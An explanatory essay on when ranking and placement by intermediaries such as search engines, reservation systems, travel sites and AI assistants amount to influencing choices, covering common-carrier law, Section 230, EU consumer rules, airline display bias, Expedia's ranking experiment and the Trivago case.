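# When ranking and placing information counts as acting on people's choices: the legal line and moral responsibility

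## What passing on, ranking and influencing mean in law and ethics

An information intermediary is a business that connects people who have something to say or sell with people who want to find it. Examples include telephone companies, bookshops, search engines, social media platforms and AI assistants. In the United States and the European Union, the law is more lenient toward an intermediary that only passes on what others have written than toward one that shapes what its users do with it. Judges developed much of this distinction in cases about newspapers, booksellers and telephone companies, and now have to apply it to software that selects, ranks, rewrites and acts. Philosophers draw related distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and letting it happen. Designers of AI systems also need some version of these distinctions to decide which effects on a user a system should take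 into account.

### One query, four services

Take a parent who wants to know which electric heater is safe for a child's bedroom.

With only a broadband connection, the parent types in the addresses of the fire service's advice page, a shop and a review site. The connection delivers each page as its author wrote it. The parent alone decides which sites to open, whom to believe, whether to get a heater and, if so, which one.

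A search engine responds to the question with a page of links. The parent still reads, compares and chooses, and can scroll down to the fortieth result, but starts from the handful of pages that the software put at the top.

An AI assistant reads some of those pages and replies with a paragraph that recommends an oil-filled radiator with a cut-out switch and names two models. The parent can open the sources to check the answer. Otherwise, the parent only decides whether to accept it and which of the two models to buy.

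An AI agent with a budget of £80 searches, compares, fills the basket and pays. The parent gives the instruction at the start, perhaps presses a button to confirm, and has the right to return the purchase.

The web pages may be identical in all four cases, but the cases differ in how much the service has decided before the parent looks. They do not fall in a strict order, because an agent that shows five heaters and asks for a choice leaves more to the parent than an assistant that names only one.

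### Score, sort, place

Ranking means putting items in order. Software usually does this by giving each item a score and then sorting by the score. Suppose a shop sells three heaters, A, B and C, and estimates that out of every 100 people who see each one, 6 will buy A, 4 will buy B and 2 will buy C. Sorting by likely purchases gives A, B, C. Now suppose the maker of A pays the shop £1 on each sale, the maker of B £2 and the maker of C £5. Per 100 viewers the shop can expect £6 from A, £8 from B and £10 from C, so sorting by expected commission gives C, B, A. The product descriptions are the same in both cases. The shop chooses the score, the software sorts by it mechanically, and a shopper looking at the finished list cannot tell which score was used.

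Placement means where and how prominently an item appears, including whether it appears at all. If the screen has room for only two heaters, ranking by commission score leaves out A, the one most people would have bought. The position effect is the change in how often people choose an item due to its place alone. If 2 in 100 people buy C from the bottom of the list and 5 in 100 buy it, unchanged, from the top, the position effect is 3 purchases per 100 people.

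In law, "ranking" can cover more than a sorted list. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), the EU's general law against unfair selling to consumers, now defines it as the relative prominence that a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. Lawmakers added this definition after the directive was first adopted. Under this wording, an assistant that names one heater aloud before another would seem to rank them.

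Three kinds of AI system build on this machinery. One is the recommender system, which selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting the user's reaction. The user doesn't have to ask a question first. A video recommender, for example, estimates the chance that a person will watch each candidate video to the end or press "like", combines these estimates into a score, and shows the highest-scoring videos. William Fry's *For You AI Recommender Systems and the Digital Services Act* quotes the definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers any wholly or partly automated system that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information.

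In a retrieval-augmented assistant, software turns the question into a search and gives the few highest-scoring passages to a language model along with the question. The model then writes a new text based on them. The passages are still ranked, but the parent never sees the ranked list, and the model also selects what to use from the passages and how to word the answer.

A tool-using agent takes actions for its user. The model proposes a step (a search, a click on "buy"), and other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next step. The agent may rely on a search engine and on a shop's own sorted list, so one purchase can depend on several rankings that are made by different companies and that the buyer doesn't see.

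### Must the business serve all alike?

A common carrier is a business that must by law serve all comers on equal terms. A 2026 judgment of the Ohio Court of Appeals, excerpted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026), traces this duty from a 1348 case about a ferryman to innkeepers, farriers and carriers of goods. American legislators later extended similar regulation to railways, telegraphs and telephones. The federal rule for communications carriers, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, forbids unreasonable discrimination in charges or services and any undue preference for a particular person, class of persons or locality.

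The Ohio judges had to decide whether Google Search is a common carrier. The state had sued in 2021 out of concern that Google put first whatever information best served its profits. Under Ohio's common law (the law that judges have built up case by case), a common carrier is a business that transports other people or their property and holds itself out as ready to serve the public indifferently. The court held that Google Search does neither. A query travels to Google in the user's own words, but the state's complaint concerned the results. To produce those, Google consults its own index, applies its ranking, filters the results and assembles a new page. The court called this "curation and synthesis, not carriage". Judges in carriage cases have also traditionally tested for equal terms by checking whether a price is fair, and people pay nothing to search.

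The ruling covers only what judges may do without a statute, and the court accepted that legislatures have more freedom to act. But it also warned that a duty to carry or rank speech would run into constitutional free speech protections. Goldman (2026), in *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, a scornful commentary on the state's case, reads the warning as taking back most of that freedom.

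### Whose words are they?

Defamation law, which deals with false statements that damage a reputation, assigns liability according to each party's role in spreading the statement. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is as liable as the author. A distributor, such as a bookshop or library, is liable only once it knows, or has reason to know, what the statement says. A conduit, which transmits other people's information without choosing or altering it, is generally not liable.

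*Lunney v. Prodigy Servs. Co.* (1999), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, is a clear example of the conduit role. An impostor opened accounts with the internet provider Prodigy in the name of Alexander Lunney, a teenage Boy Scout, and sent a scoutmaster a threatening e-mail. Lunney sued Prodigy, but the court held that the company had not published the e-mail. The judges compared Prodigy to a telephone company, which nobody wants or expects to supervise its customers' conversations, and contrasted it with a telegraph company, whose staff take a direct part in sending messages.

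In a footnote in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, the Supreme Court of California gives a practical reason for making a distributor's liability depend on knowledge: publishers ordinarily know what is in their copy, but it is unreasonable to expect a bookseller to know the particulars of every title in stock. That reason does not excuse a bookseller who does know.

Online services did not fit these roles well. Rozenshtein (2023), in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230*, describes the two cases that made the problem urgent. CompuServe, an early online service, did not review what appeared on a forum it carried, and a court treated it as a distributor. Prodigy moderated its "Money Talk" message board and had likened itself to a newspaper, so in 1995 another court treated it as a publisher. A company that moderated its boards therefore faced more legal risk than one that did not.

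Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The dispute is then over who provided the information. Anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it counts as a provider and has no immunity for it. If a search engine links to a review that falsely accuses a heater maker of faking safety tests, the reviewer provided the accusation. It is less clear who provided it when an AI assistant writes a similar sentence after reading six reviews.

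A federal appeals court decided in 1997, in *Zeran v. America Online*, that Section 230 immunity protects a service even after it has received a complaint. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the service would have to investigate every complaint, and anyone who disliked a post could create the threat of a lawsuit simply by complaining. The Supreme Court of California adopted that reading while conceding that it had "some troubling consequences". Rozenshtein doubts that Congress meant to go so far, since the same statute made it a crime to send indecent material to minors. The reading has nevertheless prevailed, although Huddleston explains in *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* that appeals courts now disagree about whether the immunity covers a platform's own recommendations.

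EU law continued to base liability largely on knowledge. The Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, distinguishes a "mere conduit", which transmits users' information or provides access to a network, from a host, which stores information at a user's request. VISCHER's *ECJ Russmedia ruling* (2025), a law firm's commentary, sums up the hosting exemption as "no liability without knowledge". A host is not liable for illegal content if it does not know about it and removes it quickly after finding out. The exemption applies only if the host's role is passive, technical and neutral. On VISCHER's reading, a host may still index what it stores and offer a search function. It loses the exemption once its role gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. The later case of Coyote System concerns whether ordering content by algorithm amounts to control.

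### Does the practice mislead or distort a decision?

In consumer protection law, the EU directive treats a trader's practice as unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. A practice distorts behaviour materially if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a "transactional decision" the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Such decisions include whether to buy, on what terms, and whether to keep or return the product. The average consumer is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, and a court must judge for itself how such a person is likely to react. If a practice foreseeably affects only a vulnerable group, the court considers the average member of that group instead.

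A practice can mislead through its overall presentation even if every fact in it is correct. It can also mislead by omission, where the trader hides information the buyer needs or fails to disclose a commercial purpose that is not clear from the context. A separate rule covers "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to pressure the consumer. Ordinary persuasion remains legal, and the directive's preamble expressly allows product placement and brand differentiation that do not impair an informed choice.

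Knowledge and authorship matter much less here than in defamation. A court can order a trader to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. So the shop that sorts heaters by commission cannot settle the case by pointing out that the manufacturers wrote all the descriptions. A court would consider how the order of those descriptions was likely to affect a buyer's decision.

### Moral terms, and two questions of responsibility

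Doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, seems different from allowing it, such as failing to throw a rope to someone who is drowning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that if this difference does not matter morally, we should not object to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, and our failure to prevent distant deaths from malnutrition should cause an outcry. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, accept that doing harm is no worse than allowing it.

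*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) surveys a further dispute over exactly where the boundary between doing and allowing harm lies. Philippa Foot asked whether the agent started or sustained the sequence of events that led to the harm, and Warren Quinn asked whether the agent contributed through action or inaction. Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett proposed tests that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Jeff McMahan examined cases in which someone removes a barrier that was holding back harm. A search engine that stops showing a fire-safety warning looks like such a case.

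A person intends a harm when it is their aim or a means to their aim, and merely foresees it when they expect it only as a by-product. A shop owner who sorts heaters by commission, knowing that those without a cut-out switch pay the most, foresees that more children will sleep beside one. The owner does not intend this, and would be just as content if those heaters were safe.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often without the person noticing. Accounts differ on several points, including whether the manipulator must intend it. A shop gives a parent a reason when it says which heaters lack a cut-out switch. If it instead puts a photograph of a burnt nursery beside every heater except the one it wants to sell, it exploits the parent's fear, even if every photograph is genuine.

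These terms bear on two questions that are easy to confuse. Suppose the agent buys heater C, which then starts a fire. One question is who is held responsible for the harm afterwards: the manufacturer, the shop, the company that runs the agent, the parent, or several of them, each for a share. Courts approach this question with rules about knowledge, contract and proximate cause, which is a cause close enough to the harm, and foreseeable enough, to make someone liable.

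The other question, which arises before the purchase, is which effects on the parent and the child the system should count as its own doing when it acts. It might count only whether the heater arrives within budget. It might also count the fire risk, or that the parent never heard of a safer model at the same price. Designers settle this, knowingly or not, through the instructions they give the system and through its training objective, which is the quantity they adjust it to increase, such as clicks, time spent or approval.

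Legal liability and moral responsibility can differ. A legislature may make a company pay for a harm that nobody could have foreseen, simply because the company is best able to bear the cost. The law may also protect a company from being sued over an effect that its designers knew about and could have programmed the system to avoid.

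## Airline reservation screens and the duty to carry without favour

In the early 1980s, an American planning a flight often called a travel agent, who typed the request into a terminal that belonged to an airline. American Airlines owned the largest of these reservation systems, Sabre, and United the second largest, Apollo. *Estimating the Effects of Display Bias in Computer Reservation Systems* (1990) recounts that the industry had earlier planned a joint system, but the plan failed after both companies withdrew to build their own. Each system also listed competitors' flights, since a terminal that showed only one airline would have been of little use to an agent. The competitors paid to be listed, and the system's owner decided where their flights appeared on the screen.

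### How the owners came first

The Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, in *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), gave an imaginary example of how an owner could tilt the list. A customer asks for a flight from Denver to New York around noon. Frontier has one at 12:00 and United has an otherwise identical one at 12:25. United's Apollo system adds a 30-minute "penalty" to each competitor's flight, so it treats Frontier's as leaving at 12:30. United's flight is then 25 minutes from the requested time and Frontier's is 30, so United's is listed first.

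The agent could still read the true departure times. But each screen showed only eight flights, and adjustments like this one could push a better flight onto the next screen, which the agent had to press a button to see. Agents worked in a hurry, and the customer on the phone could not see the screen.

A ranking formula could also favour its owner without mentioning any airline. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes what staff at American called "screen science". They had noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, so they chose ranking criteria that favoured American's flights, such as particular connecting airports. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that preferential display was the "competitive raison d'etre" for having created Sabre.

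A post on a pilots' forum by the user "forgot to bid" (2010) describes a 1981 study by American Airlines in which agents chose the flight on the first line more than half the time and a flight on the first screen 92 percent of the time. This is a secondhand report, and even if the numbers are right, they don't isolate the effect of position, because a fair list also puts a good flight on top and agents would often choose it on its merits. Measuring that effect would require moving the same flight up and down the list and counting its bookings.

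*Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined a 1983 analysis for United, which estimated that the airline earned 13 percent more revenue when an agency used Apollo than when it used another airline's system. United replied that about half of this was business it had merely avoided losing to a competitor's terminal. The GAO accepted that owning a reservation system brought in extra ticket sales, but found too little evidence to estimate their value. Even by United's own estimate, those sales produced about $42 million in profit between 1978 and 1984.

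### The 1984 ban and the ways around it

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines until its abolition under deregulation, banned display bias in 1984. Its rule required airlines that owned reservation systems to display flights without bias, charge booking fees without discrimination and share the systems' data at a reasonable cost. Sandvig and colleagues point out that anyone could also demand to know the criteria for ordering flights and the weight given to each criterion. The rule did not bind the one system that no airline owned, because the Board had no authority over it.

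The Board used its power to stop unfair methods of competition and deceptive practices, without declaring the systems common carriers, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the rule. Bias was unfair to competitors because it took passengers from them for reasons unrelated to price or service, and it deceived travellers because their agents gave them worse advice than they realised.

United and American responded to the ban on discriminatory prices by replacing the varied booking fees on their systems with uniform ones. This more than tripled the charge for some airlines and lowered it for others. Republic Airlines complained in court that the ban had raised its bill. Most of the airline officials interviewed for the GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) believed that the way the systems handled their owners' flights behind the screen still gave the owners a significant advantage. United and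 American said that these differences in handling had little effect on bookings.

The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) describes a display that Apollo introduced after the ban, using an apparently neutral formula. The formula favoured connecting flights on airlines with large hub networks, including United, over one-stop flights on smaller airlines that flew point to point. A one-stop Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to Burbank could appear well below connections that left up to an hour earlier and landed later. Alaska estimated that the display would cost it $15 million a year. That figure is the complainant's own, but the Seattle to Burbank ranking is hard to justify, since few travellers want to leave earlier, change planes and arrive later. The department's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)*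 (1997) then required every system to offer at least one display without a blanket preference for connections within a single airline.

### Why the American rules lapsed

By 2004 the US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems, which removed the main reason for the rules. Travellers had also begun to book for themselves, and the share of tickets booked online rose from 7 percent in 1999 to 30 percent in 2002 (GAO 2003). The Department of Transportation let most of the rules expire in January 2004 and the ban on display bias in July.

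The department still thought that the order of listings could affect bookings. It observed that the systems' owners wanted to sell favourable positions, that airlines would buy them only if they brought in bookings, and that experience suggested they would. It expected competition to reduce the systems' market power over time, and gave the industry six months to prepare.

Some economists opposed regulating the systems at all, including Boudreaux et al. (1992) in *Beneficent Bias*. In the 2004 proceedings, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argued that Alaska could have outbid United for the better position or cut its fares. The department doubted that this was practical, and replied that the harm did not fall only on Alaska, because travellers got incomplete information whoever won the bidding. Others compared the practice to a supermarket selling its best shelf space.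 The department answered that a shopper can look along the whole shelf, while the traveller never sees the agent's screen. A customer who ended up on a worse flight would probably assume that the better one had sold out, and have no reason to change agents.

A weaker rule, which the department adopted in 2016, has since replaced the ban (eCFR, *Electronic Airline Information Systems*, 2016). It covers flight search websites as well as agents' terminals. A site may now favour an airline because of its identity, but it must disclose this in a notice at the top of every results page. The flights that best meet the user's criteria must also come first or stand out more than the others.

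The European Union has kept its prohibition, which dates from 1989 and is now set out in a 2009 code of conduct. On 13 May 2026 the European Commission, in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), proposed to repeal the code but keep its duty of neutral display and extend that duty to consumer sites that sell air, rail, road and water travel. Small and medium-sized firms would be exempt. The proposal lists the permitted default criteria, including final price, travel time, departure time and emissions, and forbids any criterion that relates "directly or indirectly" to the operator's identity unless the user asks for it. The Austrian Parliament's page tracking the file, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows that a scrutiny period opened on 8 June 2026. The 2009 code stays in force until the EU's legislators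 adopt a replacement.

### A pipe can treat everyone alike

Common carriage, the older way of forbidding favouritism, requires carriers to serve all comers. There are two reasons for this duty. First, a ferryman who invites the public to his landing stage and then turns one traveller away has let down someone who relied on the invitation. Second, if his is the only boat for miles, he can charge that traveller whatever he likes.

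The second reason, market power, explains why lawmakers care about carriage, but it is not part of the definition that the Ohio court applied to Google. A ferryman is a carrier and a retailer is not, however many competitors each has. The reservation systems did have market power, even those with a modest share of the market. Most agencies used a single system, so an airline could reach an agency's customers only through the system that agency had chosen.

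Equal treatment is easy to define for a telephone line. Two callers pay the same price, and the company puts both calls through unaltered. If the line is busy, the company can serve callers in the order they rang. Serving one caller need not disadvantage the other, except by making them wait.

On a reservation screen, every flight that moves up the list pushes another one down. Any order of eight flights puts one first and one last, so the owner of the list cannot give all eight the same treatment. The owner can at most apply the same rule to all of them, and someone has to choose that rule. Suppose one flight costs $180 and takes five hours, and another costs $260 and takes two and a half. Sorting by price puts the first flight on top and sorting by time puts the second on top, though both rules are neutral between airlines.

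Forbidding the use of the airline's name is not enough either. If no two of eight flights have the same times, stops and connecting airports, a programmer can write a formula from those features alone that puts the flights in any of the 40,320 possible orders. Screen science used such formulas. So the Department of Transportation defined bias more broadly, as ranking on any basis other than neutral criteria that reflect consumers' general preferences. This works fairly well for flights, because most people want to pay less and arrive sooner. People agree much less about what makes one news article or medical web page better than another.

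### Broadband, Texas and Ohio

Recent American disputes have not followed this difference between pipes and lists very closely. An internet connection is about as pure a pipe as most people use, yet federal communications law does not treat it as common carriage. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission tried to classify broadband companies as carriers and to forbid them to block lawful traffic, slow it, or take payment for giving some of it priority. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down that order in January 2025. The statute separates "telecommunications", which means sending a user's chosen information without changing it, from an "information service", which gives users the capability to obtain, store or process information. The judges held that broadband companies offer the second, since they enable customers to retrieve information held elsewhere. They were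 interpreting the statute's wording and did not find that equal treatment of internet traffic would be hard to define. The three prohibitions were fairly clear.

Texas, by contrast, declared in a 2021 law, H.B. 20, that social media platforms, which rank what users see, function as common carriers. The law forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to "censor" users because of their viewpoint, which includes denying a post "equal access or visibility". Litigation continues after the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts in *Moody v. NetChoice* and strongly hinted that the Constitution protects a platform's choices about its feed.

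A feed that shows ten of 500 available posts cannot make them all equally visible. But the Texas law forbids only discrimination by viewpoint, and a platform could comply by showing the newest posts first. Ranking by predicted interest causes trouble because people tend to press "like" on opinions they share. A formula that never looks at viewpoint can therefore still show conservatives mostly conservative posts and progressives mostly progressive ones. Alaska Airlines had the same kind of complaint about Apollo's formula, but in that case a regulator could use arrival times to show that something was wrong.

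Ohio's suit against Google has gone further through the courts. The state objected mainly to self-preference, which is close to what the Civil Aeronautics Board banned. Jones Day (2025), the law firm that defended Google, recounts that the trial court dismissed a claim that Google Search was a public utility but let the carriage claim proceed. In August 2025 the same court rejected that claim too. The judge reasoned that a results page, even if it counts as a product, is Google's own, "compiled anew" for each user (quoted by Goldman). The state appealed, and *Ohio Appeals Panel Questions Google Common Carrier Case* (Perlman, 2026) reports that at a hearing in April 2026 the judges asked how manageable a common carrier's duty would be for Google. On 8 June they ruled for Google. Dave Yost, the attorney general who brought the case, had already left office, and Goldman doubts that the office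 will want to keep litigating without him.

There is still a serious argument for a carriage duty on Google. Google invites everyone to search, and many customers may never see a business that it places on the fourth page. In *AG Yost Appeals Ruling in Google Common Carrier Case* (2025), Ohio Attorney General Yost complained that one company has "the power to stack the deck". Users can switch search engines in seconds, whereas travel agencies faced heavy charges for leaving their reservation system contracts early. But a user who never learns what the page left out has little reason to switch, like the airline passenger who assumed that the better flight was full.

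The court replied that Google creates the page it delivers, which amounts to saying that ordering the results is the service itself. A search engine that passed on every matching page in no particular order would be useless.

This seems right as an objection to the carriage label, but it proves less about favouritism, because the same description fits Sabre. American's software also compiled a new page for each request from American's own database, and much of that page's usefulness came from the ordering of the flights. The Board still banned bias on the screen, under a law about unfair and deceptive practices. A legislature could likewise forbid a search engine to promote its owner's services without claiming that the engine carries anything. The Ohio judges themselves thought concerns about Google's influence might support narrow legislation on transparency or demonstrable harms.

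Free speech is the harder obstacle, because a government that dictates the order of opinions is regulating speech. A general search page ranks opinions as well as things for sale, while a list of flights ranks only things for sale, which have prices and arrival times. A ban on self-preference in shopping or travel results would probably raise fewer problems than a duty of neutrality across all of search, though American courts could object to either.

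### A screen with one line

Goldman suggests, not very seriously, that someone may next sue to have AI answers treated as common carriage. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a flight from Denver to New York around noon, and it replies with only United's 12:25. The answer is like a reservation screen with room for one flight. On an ordinary reservation screen, the traveller could still find Frontier's noon flight further down the list or on the next screen, but the assistant's answer leaves it out and offers no way to see more flights.

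The American rule of 2016 fits this case badly. Its disclosure duties apply only to an "integrated display", one that includes flights from more than one airline. On a literal reading, an assistant that names a single United flight would not have to disclose that it favours United. The rule separately requires a system to present information objectively, according to the criteria the user selected, and a regulator could rely on that. But its more precise test requires only that the best match appear no less prominently than any other option on display, so a single option passes automatically. The Commission's proposal would handle this case better, because it requires a display to be "comprehensive" as well as neutral and lets users re-sort by any of the listed criteria. A lone recommendation would probably not satisfy that unless the assistant also offered the alternatives.

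A duty not to favour could still require an assistant that gives only one answer to state its criterion ("this is the cheapest nonstop before 1 p.m.") and to list the runners-up on request. Where two flights are equally good, the assistant could alternate between them, so that over a thousand similar requests each airline gets about half the recommendations. This is fair to the airlines and leaves travellers no worse off, but only if the flights really are equally good. Otherwise, it sends about half the travellers to the worse flight.

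The 1984 duty to reveal the weight of each criterion would be much harder to apply to an AI assistant. Sabre's programmers could write down their weights, but a language model has billions of internal numerical weights that do not correspond to a list such as "price, 40 percent". An inspector would do better to test the answers. Researchers have long tested for discrimination by employers by sending out matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and Sandvig and colleagues propose adapting this method. The inspector could submit a thousand pairs of requests with the same flight details, swapping the two airlines' names within each pair. If the assistant keeps recommending whichever flight is labelled United, then the name is influencing the choice.

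That result would need interpreting, because an airline's name also carries information. If United cancelled fewer flights than Frontier, a good human agent would consider that, and an assistant that did the same would fail the test without having favoured anyone improperly. The inspector could correct for this by stating both airlines' cancellation rates in every request. The Commission's proposal is blunter. A site could probably rank by cancellation record only for a traveller who asked, because reliability is not among the default criteria and the record relates at least indirectly to the airline's identity.

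## Hotel listings: what order does to bookings, and when it misleads

The airlines' figures could not isolate the effect of position. Shuffling the list is one way to measure it. The online travel agency Expedia did this with hotels and released the data for a data-mining competition in 2013. The economist Raluca Ursu analysed the data in *The Power of Rankings* (2018).

### The Expedia experiment

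Ursu's dissertation of the same title (2016) describes how people who searched for a hotel between November 2012 and June 2013 saw, at random, either Expedia's usual list or a shuffled one. The usual list starts with the hotels that the software predicts people will click and book. Ursu's sample has 166,036 searches, just under a third of them with shuffled results, and the average page showed 27 hotels.

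In the shuffled lists, hotels in the first five places got about 6 more clicks per 100 viewings than similar hotels below twentieth place, and hotels in places six to ten got just under 3 more. In Ursu's online appendix to *The Power of Rankings*, the odds of a click are about 5.6 times as high in first place as in last.

Once someone had opened a hotel's page, the hotel's place in the list made no detectable difference to whether they booked. In the shuffled part of the sample, about 7 in 100 clicks led to a booking. The rate for the top five places differed from the rate below twentieth place by about 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.5 points.

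Order still affected which hotels got bookings. Suppose 1,000 people see a hotel at the top of the list and 120 click on it, while 30 would have clicked on it at the bottom. If 7 percent of those who click then book in either case, the hotel gets about eight bookings at the top and two at the bottom.

In Expedia's usual lists, by contrast, people who clicked on a high-placed hotel were also more likely to book it. The shuffled lists suggest that this was because the software had put more suitable hotels near the top. An analyst with only the usual lists might have concluded that the high place itself made people more likely to book after clicking.

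People might click near the top because they take a high place as a sign of quality, or because they stop looking. Ursu used an advertisement to separate these explanations. On most pages, Expedia reserved the fifth place for an "opaque offer", a discounted room in an unnamed hotel. This pushed the fifth hotel down to sixth place on the page. It was still fifth among the hotels, so people had no new reason to think worse of it, but they clicked on it less. Ursu concluded that order works through the effort of looking, not through what people expect of a hotel.

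Position therefore affects bookings mostly through attention, although the evidence against persuasion is a little weaker than it looks. People who scroll down to the twenty-fifth hotel and open it probably have a particular reason to like it, so they should be more likely to book it than people who open whatever comes first. They booked about equally often, so a top position could have a small persuasive effect that offsets the difference in motivation.

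Ursu put the average effect of one position at $1.92, for rooms that cost about $160 a night. Earlier researchers, who had no shuffled lists, estimated as much as $35. Ursu's sample leaves out people who clicked on nothing and people who re-sorted or filtered the list, so the results describe people who took the list as it came. On a similar travel site, about a third of searches for Manhattan hotels involved sorting or filtering.

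More recent field evidence is less direct. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) examines how shoppers respond to products that look different from the others in their search results. The association between looking different and shoppers' response was about 3.5 times as strong among the top ten products as in the full list, and about six times as strong among the top five, probably because shoppers never saw many of the products further down. This fits Ursu's explanation but does not measure the effect of position. Researchers still measure that with Expedia's shuffled searches, which *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses to simulate a marketplace.

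The order of listings can serve both customers and the platform. Ursu calculated that Expedia would also benefit from sorting hotels by their estimated value to customers. But when customers stop looking early, a platform can also profit from choosing what they see first. *The Limits of Search Algorithms* (2025) presents a theoretical model with one platform and two sellers, in which the most profitable algorithm tends to put the more expensive seller first once searching takes enough effort.

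### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago compares hotel prices. For each hotel, it shows offers from several booking sites, and clicking on an offer takes the user to the site that made it. That site pays Trivago a fee for the click, whether or not the user books, and sets the amount by bidding. Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, sued Trivago over how it used these fees on its Australian site between December 2016 and September 2019. The facts below come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020).

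Each hotel's entry had one offer in large green type, with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button. Three more offers appeared beside it in smaller type, and the rest were behind a "More Deals" button. Trivago's software calculated a composite score for every offer and put the highest-scoring one in green. The room price and the fee the booking site bid mattered most to the score. The score did not include extras such as free breakfast or free cancellation. If a booking site bid less than a minimum fee, its offer did not appear.

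Parts of Trivago's real formula are confidential, but an invented one can show how such a score works. Suppose the score is ten times the fee a booking site pays per click, minus the price of the room. A room at $180 from a site that pays $2 per click scores 20 − 180 = −160. The same room at $170 from a site that pays $0.50 scores 5 − 170 = −165. The more expensive offer ranks first because of its higher fee. A customer who takes it pays $10 more, and Trivago earns an extra $1.50.

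Each side hired a computer scientist to examine the real algorithm, with data from three dates and four cities. The ACCC's expert looked at which offers had reached the top and found that the fee accounted for 53 to 59 percent of the outcome and the price for about 1 percent. Trivago's expert varied the prices and fees, recalculated which offers came top, and found that the price accounted for 46 to 60 percent and the fee for 34 to 45 percent.

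Both can be right, because under the invented formula, if five sites all charge $180, the fee alone decides which one wins, but a site that raised its price to $220 would lose to the others if their bids were similar. The judge did not choose between the methods, because even the analysis by Trivago's own expert found that the fee was a very significant factor.

The experts agreed on the results. In 66.8 percent of listings, the top offer was more expensive than at least one alternative. For many customers the difference was small, since the top offer was within 1 percent of the cheapest in 63.1 percent of listings and within 10 percent in 88.7 percent. But when the top offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee than the cheapest offer 95.9 percent of the time.

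### When an order becomes a claim

Trivago claimed in television advertisements that it made it easy to find "the ideal hotel for the best price", and it admitted that the advertisements were misleading. But it disputed the ACCC's argument that the display presented the green offer as the cheapest for that hotel, or as more attractive than the others in some other way. The judge agreed with the ACCC because of the offer's colour, the size of its type and the space around it. A Trivago employee had written in an email that changing the layout of prices had "a significant impact on user behaviour".

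Trivago replied that the green offer was often better. Booking sites can afford to bid more when their clicks tend to turn into bookings, so a high bid might indicate an attractive offer. Trivago's expert compared pairs of offers and found that any significant difference in extras favoured the top offer. The judge was not persuaded, because neither expert could see how booking sites set their bids and nobody had put a value on the extras. A high bid might equally mean that a booking site keeps a larger margin on a more expensive room.

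Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected Trivago's appeal in November 2020, in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). The ACCC then sought a penalty of at least A$90 million, while Trivago proposed no more than A$15 million. The court set it at A$44.7 million in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), of which A$30.6 million was for the first 17 months.

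Over the whole period, users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and 93 percent of those clicks were on the green offer. In about 57 million cases that offer was not the cheapest. The 93 percent does not measure the effect of position, because the green offer was also displayed larger and was usually close to the lowest price.

The ACCC complained only about Trivago's choice of one offer for each hotel, not about the order of the hotels on the page. The court's injunction bars the company, for five years, from presenting a top offer as the cheapest or otherwise the most attractive when it is neither, but the court did not forbid Trivago to use fees in its score. The American ban on display bias in airline reservation systems went further, because it applied to the order itself, whatever the system's owner told travel agents about it.

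### Rules on deception and paid placement

American consumer law has no general rule for rankings. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

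Trivago's green offer would easily meet the test for deception. The case for unfairness is weaker, because users could often have avoided the more expensive room by clicking "More Deals".

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a site that lets consumers search among offers from different sellers must explain the main parameters behind its ranking and their relative importance. The explanation must be directly accessible from the results page, but the site does not have to publish its formula.

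The directive's blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances also includes showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements and any payment made specifically for a higher place. A higher commission can count as such a payment if it buys a better position, but an ordinary listing fee does not. The rule also seems to cover paid recommendations in AI answers, at least when they respond to a consumer's search.

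### Amazon Prime: order and obstruction

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case about its Prime subscription. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used confusing screens to enrol millions of people without their consent and had knowingly made it hard for them to cancel. According to IBTimes UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*, Amazon reportedly called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's long epic. Customers had to go through several screens, decline special offers and confirm their decision more than once.

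Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to a law firm's summary (Willkie, 2025). A spokesman said the company had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

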